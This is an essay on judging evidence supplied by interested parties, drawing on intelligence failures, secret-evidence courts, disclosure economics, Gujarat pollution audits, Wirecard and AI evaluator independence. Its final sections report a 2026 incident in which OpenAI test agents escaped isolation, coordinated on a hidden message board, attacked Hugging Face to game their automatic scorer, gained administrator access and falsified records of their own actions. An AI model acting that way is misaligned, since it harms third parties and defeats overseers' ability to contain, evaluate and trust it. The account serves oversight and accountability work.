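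Some of the American evidence did come by another route. In February 2002, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He had taken this to mean uranium, but said he knew of no contract. His account supports the claim that Iraq was interested, though it depends on his interpretation of a vague phrase. The CIA's report described Wilson as "a contact with excellent access" but no established reporting record, so readers would not have known from this description that the agency had sent him.

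The US Senate's intelligence committee thought that analysts could reasonably suspect an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium until the forged documents arrived in October 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported that the British and American inquiries both found the claim better supported than most people believed. Yet in June 2003 the CIA decided that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Both judgements can be reasonable if Britain had sources that the CIA lacked. The circularity of the American reports of a sale does not prove that the British reports of an approach were also circular.

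### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

After Iraq, European governments had good reason to be wary of dramatic American intelligence. From the autumn of 2021, the United States and Britain told their allies that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also published some of their intelligence, including an alleged Russian plan to install a friendly government in Kyiv. French and German officials could see that Russia had massed troops, but many doubted that Vladimir Putin would use them for a full invasion. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv.

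General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right that Russia would invade Ukraine. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. That view of the cost was sensible, but it was not evidence that Putin shared it. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Iraq by not considering that Saddam Hussein might destroy his weapons and still obstruct the inspectors. In both cases, assessors relied too heavily on their own idea of what a leader would do.

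An ally could have checked part of the warning without access to secret sources. Commercial satellite images showed Russian troops and equipment near the border, whereas images of Curveball's site contradicted him. But the troops alone did not show whether Putin intended to invade, because he would also have needed them for a convincing bluff. Preparations that serve little purpose in a bluff were better evidence. In late January, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, although Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied it. Even moving blood would not have proved that Putin intended to invade, since it could also have made a bluff more convincing.

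Agreement between Washington and London deserved less weight than it seemed, because the two countries share so much intelligence. Extensive sharing had also helped to produce the apparent consensus among Western services about Iraq. An ally would have learned more by asking how many separate kinds of evidence supported the warning. Later press accounts described it as based on satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. By contrast, the reports of Iraq's mobile laboratories came from four people. One supplied about 100 reports and the other three supplied one each, and one of those three was the subject of a fabrication notice.

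The suppliers' past record was of little help. The United States was wrong in 2003 and right in 2022, and it was wrong again in expecting Kyiv to fall within days. Before the invasion, news organisations reported 16 February as a possible date for the attack, but no attack came that day. A sceptic could fairly have counted that against the warnings, but only slightly, because an attacker can change the date.

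Tests chosen in hindsight can easily be made to give the right answer. Still, a receiver could have asked some useful questions in each case at the time, such as whether the supplier would let anyone else question the source, whether the evidence came from more than one kind of collection, and whether anything the receiver could see for itself contradicted the claim. Curveball did badly on all three. The warnings about Ukraine did well on the last two but left real doubt about Putin's intentions. An ally could still move its embassy staff or prepare sanctions despite that doubt, because these steps would have done little harm if the Americans had been wrong.

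### Evidence that one side cannot test

A judge has less freedom to wait. If the government wants to keep someone in prison based on an intelligence report, she has to decide whether the report is good enough, even when the prisoner cannot find out how officials produced it.

*Latif v. Obama* concerned Adnan Latif, a Yemeni whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay since 2002. The government relied mainly on one intelligence report of what he had told an interviewer. Latif said the report misrepresented his words, and that he had travelled to the region for treatment of a head injury. In 2010 a trial judge found the report not reliable enough and ordered Latif's release. A federal appeals court in Washington set that order aside in 2011, by two votes to one.

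The majority applied the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Judge Janice Rogers Brown explained that the court should presume that the report accurately recorded what Latif said, but not that what he said was true. The distinction is reasonable, but it did not help Latif much, because the alleged statements were incriminating and the court was presuming the very point he disputed, that he had made them.

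One practical argument for the presumption is that officials record very large numbers of interviews, often through interpreters and in difficult conditions, and courts cannot call everyone involved. Another is that a small mistake in a report does not show that the rest is wrong. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, replied that courts had usually applied the presumption to documents such as tax and court records, which come from procedures that judges know and can examine. He said this report came out of "the fog of war", and the judges knew almost nothing about how officials had made it.

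Tatel's argument is stronger as a matter of evidence. The weight of a record depends on how often the process behind it produces errors, and a presumption replaces that error rate with an assumption. The prisoner may rebut the presumption, but the best evidence for doing so is probably in the government's files. Curveball's case also shows that officials can handle reports as usual and still leave serious doubt about what a source said. The Supreme Court declined to hear Latif's appeal in June 2012, and he died at Guantánamo that September.

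Since 1997, Britain has used special advocates to test secret evidence. These are lawyers with security clearance who examine the evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing on behalf of a person who may not see it. They can cross-examine officials, point out contradictions and press for more disclosure. They can also ask whether two reports come from the same source, which a foreign service often can't find out.

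The main weakness is that, once an advocate has seen the secret material, she generally may not discuss the case with the person she is helping unless she gets permission. If the file places him at a meeting in Leeds on 3 May, for example, she can't ask him where he was, even though he may have spent that day in hospital in Cardiff. In 2009, in a case about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, the House of Lords ruled that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. This helps if the government discloses the meeting, but not if he learns only that he is supposed to have associated with extremists.

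When the government proposed in 2011 to extend closed hearings to more civil cases, many special advocates themselves objected that the procedure was inherently unfair and that they had no practical means of calling their own expert witnesses. In the Supreme Court that year, Lord Kerr warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead". Parliament extended the hearings anyway in 2013. The government had argued that it would otherwise have to settle claims it might have won, because defending them would reveal secrets.

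Foreign intelligence is particularly difficult for a special advocate to test, because the official she questions may never have met the source either. If she had questioned an American official about Curveball in 2002, she could have established that Defense HUMINT had not vetted him and that analysts had set aside the picture of the wall. That might have been enough to defeat the claim in court. But she could not have learned what Curveball told the Germans, because the Americans did not have the transcripts.

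## What the supplier gains by shading or selecting

The BND chose which of Curveball's statements to send to Washington and kept the transcripts to itself. Most suppliers have a similar choice, and they usually care what the assessor concludes. A supplier who wants a favourable verdict can lie, speak vaguely or disclose selectively.

Suppose the tank failed two pressure tests and then passed a third. If the factory writes "this tank has never failed a test", it is lying. If it writes that the tank "has performed satisfactorily under pressure", it is being vague, and the regulator may assume the tank's record is better than it is. If it sends her only the genuine trace from the third test, it is disclosing selectively, which means supplying only true information, chosen to favour the supplier. She can resolve vagueness by asking a precise question, and an inspection might expose the lie. Selective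 disclosure is harder to catch because every document she receives will pass any check.

Economists have studied these tactics with two kinds of model. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, one assumes that people can withhold information but not lie about it, and the other assumes that they can claim anything at no cost.

### Claims that nobody can verify

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants something different. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. In every equilibrium of their model, the speaker in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

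Suppose the regulator must set a maximum working pressure for the tank. The factory knows the highest safe pressure, but the regulator knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 bar. She wants the limit to equal the highest safe pressure. The factory would accept more risk and wants the limit 10 bar higher. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual limit and the one it wants.

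If an assessor believed exact figures, a factory whose tank was safe to 50 bar would claim 60. If she subtracted 10 from every figure to correct for this, the factory would claim 70, so no exact figure can be credible.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the factory says "weak" if the tank is safe to less than 30 bar and "strong" otherwise, and the regulator sets the limit in the middle of the range each word covers, at 15 or 65 bar. A factory whose tank is safe to 20 bar wants a limit of 30, so it will admit that the tank is weak, because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If the tank is safe to 30 bar, the factory wants a limit of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Above that, it prefers to say "strong", so it has no reason to lie in either case.

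The further apart the two sides' wishes are, the less the factory can credibly reveal:

| How much higher the factory wants the limit | The most it can credibly reveal | Regulator's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bar | The exact safe pressure | 0 bar |
| 5 bar | Below 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47 bar | 13 bar |
| 10 bar | Below or above 30 bar | 18 bar |
| 20 bar | Below or above 10 bar | 25 bar |
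| 25 bar or more | Nothing | 29 bar |

Crawford and Sobel proved a general version of this under further assumptions, including that both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. They might not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that the equilibria with ranges exist, but they corrected the proof and confirmed the theorem.

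A regulator who demands a precise figure from a factory with a stake in the outcome may therefore get more digits but no more information. The factory in the example is honest only because it too would suffer if the limit were far too high. A supplier who wants the best possible verdict regardless of the truth has no such reason for restraint, so the regulator learns nothing from its unverifiable claims. Many licence applicants are in roughly that position, so she needs evidence she can check.

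### Why silence should count as bad news

Now suppose the factory has a test record that nobody could forge, and can either show it or withhold it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of disclosure in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1979), the working paper behind Milgrom's article, includes a model in which buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

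Suppose tanks are equally likely to be strong, middling or weak, and will last 15, 8 or 4 years respectively. The regulator licenses each tank for as long as she expects it to last, and every factory wants the longest licence it can get.

1. If no factory shows its record, every tank gets the average, 9 years. A factory with a strong tank can get 15 by showing its record, so it does.
2. The regulator now knows that a silent factory has a middling or weak tank, and grants it 6 years. A factory with a middling tank was better off silent at 9 years, but it can now get 8 by showing its record.
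3. Only factories with weak tanks are still silent, so the regulator grants them 4 years, which is what they would get if they showed their records.

She has learned the quality of every tank without forcing anyone to disclose it. Economists call this unravelling. It works with any number of quality levels, because the best of the silent factories can always gain by disclosing its quality.

The argument needs several assumptions:

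| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The factory has the evidence, and the regulator knows that it does | The factory may never have run the test |
| Showing the evidence costs nothing | The record reveals how the factory treats its alloy |
| The evidence is genuine | The trace comes from another tank |
| The regulator knows which result the factory wants her to see | The factory is suing the steelmaker and would rather show a defect |
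| The regulator is sceptical enough of silence, and the factory expects her to be | She assumes that a silent factory has an average tank |

The second assumption fails when a supplier has a legitimate reason for secrecy. Suppose that showing the record would help competitors and harm the factory as much as losing five years of its licence. A factory with a strong tank would still show its record, because 15 years minus 5 is better than the 9 it could get if every factory stayed silent. A factory with a middling tank would be left with only 3 years if it showed its record, so it would stay silent. The regulator would then grant 6 years to every silent factory, which is two too few for a middling tank and two too many for a weak one. If the harm equalled 12 years, no factory would show its record, and the regulator would learn nothing from silence.

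Legal secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose the law forbids half of all factories, regardless of quality, to show their records, and the regulator can't tell which half. Among the rest, only those with weak tanks choose not to show them. Tanks whose records aren't shown will last 7.75 years on average, so the regulator gives a weak tank a licence nearly twice as long as it should, and gives a strong tank whose records the law keeps secret one about half as long as it should.

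In either case, the regulator should ask whether the stated reason applies to the missing item. A secret alloy explains why the factory won't release a metallurgical report, but not why it won't say how many tests the tank failed. She can also offer to have someone read the record in confidence, which avoids most of the harm of disclosure. If the factory still refuses, she can again treat its silence as bad news.

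Even a supplier who must report every result can gain by choosing the test. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty and thinks both kinds of error equally bad. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. If the prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 29 of the 70 innocent ones, and reports this openly, the judge convicts all 59, because slightly more than half of them are guilty.

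### Whether people are sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure in a laboratory game where a sender could reveal private information or stay silent before a receiver acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they were given repeated feedback. The senders seem to have known this, because their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

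In the tank example, factories with weak tanks gain from such trust. Suppose half of all regulators grant silent factories the average of 9 years and the other half correctly grant 4. A factory with a middling tank still does better by showing its record, but one with a weak tank can now expect 6.5 years by saying nothing. The credulous regulators are unlikely to improve with experience, because they rarely find out what a silent factory was hiding.

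### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An assessor who doubts a supplier can ask for an outside auditor's report, but in most industries the supplier chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

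Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times to measure pollution. Each plant hired its own auditor. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped measurements.

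The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

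Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants just within the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range.

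Other assessors could look for this kind of clustering without repeating any measurements. Clustering wouldn't prove fraud, because plants that spend just enough to comply would also have readings slightly below the limit. The back-checks ruled out that explanation in Gujarat.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of plants just within the limit for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were also less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

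Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with readings about six months after the last audits that were lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator usually reserved closure notices and power cuts for plants far above the limit. The average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings are genuine.

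The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor paid by the central fund. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, so a regulator who adopted only the central fund could not count on an 80 per cent reduction. The two-year study also does not show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

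### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Frontier AI developers also choose their own assessors. On 15 October 2026, Reuters reported that experts were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI deciding who reviews them. The previous month, executives of six companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires such evaluations.

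A developer that chooses its evaluators can also set their working conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but it got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even an honest evaluator has to leave something out when she has too little time, as does a Gujarat auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements.

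Unlike those auditors, SecureBio disclosed the problem when it answered AEF-1's list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. A standard list lets readers see which questions an evaluator left blank, when they might otherwise not know there was anything to disclose.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free access to products it would otherwise pay to use. It has disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in the evaluation it was reporting on have close personal relationships with AI company employees. These disclosures don't show that METR has softened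 any finding.

Free access probably threatens an evaluator's independence more if the developer can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Access guaranteed for a fixed period, whatever the results, would be similar to the flat fee paid to auditors in Gujarat, which did not depend on what they found. If the developer can end access at any time, the evaluator has much the same reason to please the developer as an auditor has to please a plant that might hire him again. Access to unreleased models is a greater concern than free computing, because an evaluator could raise money for computing but can't get an unreleased model from anyone else.

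According to Reuters, Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, and says it cannot veto their findings. SecureBio has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and freedom to publish after SecureBio finishes reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Even if Anthropic decides entirely on merit, SecureBio has a reason to avoid displeasing the company in the meantime.

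Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies, so an unwelcome finding could put that work at risk as well as the evaluation contract. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

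The companies present outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing its development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in embedded evaluators too. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. These changes would make a developer's restrictions on an evaluation easier to notice, but the developer would still choose the evaluator. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

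*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a scheme closer to Gujarat's. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company at the spending levels the paper cites. The plan would also accredit assessors, rotate them after a set period, and protect those who report interference.

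Gujarat's old system already had certification and rotation, and its auditors still filed false reports, so central selection and payment are the more promising parts of the plan. The proposal has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, but the fund could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. The two teams' results would be harder to compare than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way. Two competent AI evaluators may get different results because one found a better way of getting the model to show what it can do.

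Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified for the same kind of work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted legislation on outside verification, says the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, and they specialise in different risks. A fund looking for experts on biological weapons might have only two or three to choose from. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. The fund could still bar evaluators who own shares in the developer or have other contracts with it, but it would probably have to accept some who used to work there.

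## Whether the records supplied are complete and genuine

Even an evaluator chosen and paid by an independent fund must work largely from records that the developer hands over. She needs to know whether she has all the relevant records (completeness) and whether anyone has altered them (integrity).

Whether records are complete is a separate question from whether they are genuine. If a factory fails two pressure tests and sends only the unaltered trace from a third, the record is genuine but incomplete. If it sends all three traces but has redrawn the first two to hide the failures, the set is complete but not genuine. A trace with its last ten minutes cut off is neither complete nor genuine, because the cut removes readings and alters the trace.

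The regulator can sometimes spot an altered trace by studying it, for example if the pressure stays perfectly constant while the tank warms in the sun. She needs a second list of runs, preferably one made for another purpose, to find out whether the factory withheld other traces. If the compressor's maintenance log shows three runs in March and she has only one trace, she can ask about the other two.

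Auditors of company accounts work in the same way, and where they start depends on the error they suspect. To check that customers really owe the company money, an auditor picks entries from the company's list of customer debts and looks for the matching orders and deliveries. To check whether the company has left out debts of its own, she starts from suppliers' invoices and looks for them in the company's list of what it owes. If she started from that list, every entry she checked could be correct while the largest debt was missing.

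### How auditors rank evidence

For companies listed in the United States, the standard on audit evidence is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their auditors. Its general rules resemble those of the international standard, ISA 500. Britain's Financial Reporting Council publishes its own version of ISA 500, *ISA (UK) 500, Audit Evidence*. The first two columns below paraphrase the American rules, and the third gives a way each rule could mislead.

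| Usually more reliable | Usually less reliable | How the rule could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company | Evidence from inside the company only | The outsider is secretly working with the company |
| Information that the company keeps under effective controls | Information under weak controls | Senior managers override the controls |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence she obtains indirectly | The company stages what she sees |
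| Original documents | Copies | The original is a forgery |

The rules can also conflict with one another or with the needs of the audit. The PCAOB's *Evaluating relevance and reliability of audit evidence obtained from external sources* explains that the most relevant information may not be the most reliable, and that an auditor who uses a weaker source needs other evidence to support it. She also needs more and better evidence where the risk of a serious error is higher.

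ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from Kenya's institute of accountants, says that internal evidence may be more reliable if it comes from a reliable senior official, an employee with no financial interest in the company, or several different people. Seniority is a poor guide in a fraud, because senior officials are often best placed to commit one.

Auditors often receive outside evidence through the company they are auditing. Accounting Today's *PCAOB offers guidance on using audit evidence from outside sources* quotes guidance in which the regulator gives the example of an insurer's claims data, which come from health-care providers but sit in the insurer's own system. A rule reproduced in PCAOB (2025) requires an auditor who receives such information electronically to find out where the company got it and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed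 the information, or test the controls over it. These steps mainly guard against altered records, and a company could still withhold a file while passing on the rest unchanged.

### Asking the third party directly

An auditor can get evidence that hasn't passed through the company by writing directly to a third party, such as its bank, a procedure covered by the international standard ISA 505. She decides whom to ask, checks the address, sends the request and receives the reply herself, because a company that handled the letters could forge the answer. If the company asks her not to contact someone, she has to find out why and consider whether the refusal points to fraud.

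The value of a reply as evidence depends on the question. If an auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance of €10 million in one account, a "yes" supports that balance. If she asks for every account and loan the bank has for the company, the answer may also reveal a loan that the company left out. Neither question will uncover an account at a bank she has never heard of. Some requests ask recipients to reply only if they disagree with the figure. Silence is then weak evidence that the figure is correct, since the recipient may have thrown the letter away.

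Large companies have subsidiaries in many countries, often with different auditors. Under ISA 600, the group's auditor may use another auditor's work but remains responsible for the opinion on the group's accounts. She must consider whether the other auditor is competent and independent, help decide what needs checking, and review enough of the work to judge it. Before relying on the other firm's assurance that the cash is in order, she would want to know whether it wrote to the bank or only looked at a bank statement the subsidiary had printed. American rules also let her divide responsibility with the other firm if her report discloses it, which tells readers who did the work but does not improve the work itself.

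### The missing money at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018 and collapsed in June 2020. It had claimed to hold €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in accounts managed by trustees in Asia. The money supposedly came from partner companies that processed payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. On 22 June, Wirecard said the balances probably did not exist.

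The Financial Times reported that month that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not asked the Singapore bank OCBC directly about the money, and had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee in Singapore. Singapore prosecutors later charged a director of the trustee firm with falsifying letters about the balances.

The trustee's letters were weak evidence, because the trustee got its work from Wirecard and was only describing what a bank supposedly held. An auditor who read the auditors' ranking quickly could still have counted the letters as good evidence, since they came from a knowledgeable party outside the company. The ranking helps only if the auditor establishes for herself who the independent party is. Here it was the bank, and asking OCBC directly would probably have exposed the missing money years earlier.

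Wirecard later said that the money was at two banks in the Philippines, under a new trustee. EY received documents that appeared to come from those banks, but in June 2020 the banks told EY that the documents were false. One bank reported that an employee seemed to have fabricated a certificate. Even a reply on a bank's letterhead can be worthless if the auditor sends her question to a contact the company suggested. She should contact the head office, using details she has found herself. She could also ask the company to move much of the money into an account she can see. The sum should be large because Wirecard might have borrowed a small amount to pass that test, but could hardly have borrowed €1.9 billion.

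EY said that people in several countries had taken part in an elaborate fraud, and that even robust audits may not uncover such collusion. This defence explains why EY accepted the forged Philippine documents better than it explains why EY went years without writing to OCBC. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

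Before Wirecard collapsed, its supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate allegations of false accounting. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could neither confirm nor rule out the revenue from the partner companies because it had not received the records it needed. Six days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence to support the allegations. Investors who did not know which records KPMG lacked could not tell how little this statement meant.

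### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and reading the results. It gave them ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

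OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

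The researchers received the original transcripts, the kind of record the BND had refused to give the Americans. Each transcript records a single agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. But the researchers did not get everything METR thought such an investigation needed. METR had published its requirements on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarised them.

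| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, but access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 80 at first, then 285, and finally about 1,300 |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
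| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

### The scope OpenAI set

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt's short summary (2026), which has the same title, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that 26 June to 6 July was also in scope, or that the researchers had barely examined those days.

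OpenAI said it chose the last date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face also reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts are consistent with this. For the first date, the investigators had only OpenAI's word that no model had gained administrator access to a particular internal system earlier.

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment, and whether the test itself had contributed. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. This limit does not invalidate their findings about the week of the attack, but the report cannot support any conclusion about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

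Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive and a colleague of one of the investigators, thought the investigators had been kept away from what mattered. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, he said that they had covered a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July, was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. Wijk and colleagues do not dispute this. They list those events as out of scope and defend the exercise as a valuable early step and a good precedent.

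### Testing the transcripts for completeness

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen by searching more carefully. It also repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack, and estimated that the first transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

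A gap that large shows up even in a small sample, and it affected what the investigators understood. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a main organiser. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told the New York Times that they did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until their last day at OpenAI.

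The investigators might never have seen the fuller set of transcripts. On 3 August they asked for broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting more data would take substantial extra time. Four days later, the investigators sent a draft stating that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and invited them back to study a fuller set. Wijk and colleagues do not say what changed OpenAI's mind, but publishing that most of the evidence was missing would have given readers a reason to suspect the worst.

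The new set of 1,196 transcripts came from a simple search for any agent that had used the board in the relevant week. It overlapped with the old set, and the two together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators took another random sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent, and could not trace one. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the set contained only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

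This was a good test because the investigators started from messages that the agents had written rather than from the transcripts OpenAI had selected. Auditors check suppliers' invoices for missing debts for the same reason. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, so the test would not have revealed an omitted transcript if the matching messages were missing too. OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

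Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages on that system, and the investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files are therefore best treated as rough minimums.

### Altered transcripts and a redacted report

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The second sample of messages partly supports the attestation, because removing a passage in which an agent wrote to the board could have made a message impossible to trace. The sample provides much less evidence about passages in which an agent was only reasoning to itself.

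An honest supplier can still provide altered records if someone else changed them first. Agents had falsified some entries recording their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They argue that if agents had also made large, hidden changes, the investigators would probably have found some moderately serious cases. That argument is reasonable, but their searches missed some of the small cases.

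The finding that agents carried out an attack still holds, because they had no evident reason to invent one. Hugging Face had also published evidence in July that came from its own systems, not from OpenAI or the investigators. OpenAI's report provides less independent support, because it draws partly on the investigators' work. Doubts about the records most weaken findings that something did not happen, such as the finding that agents never managed to rewrite their earlier history.

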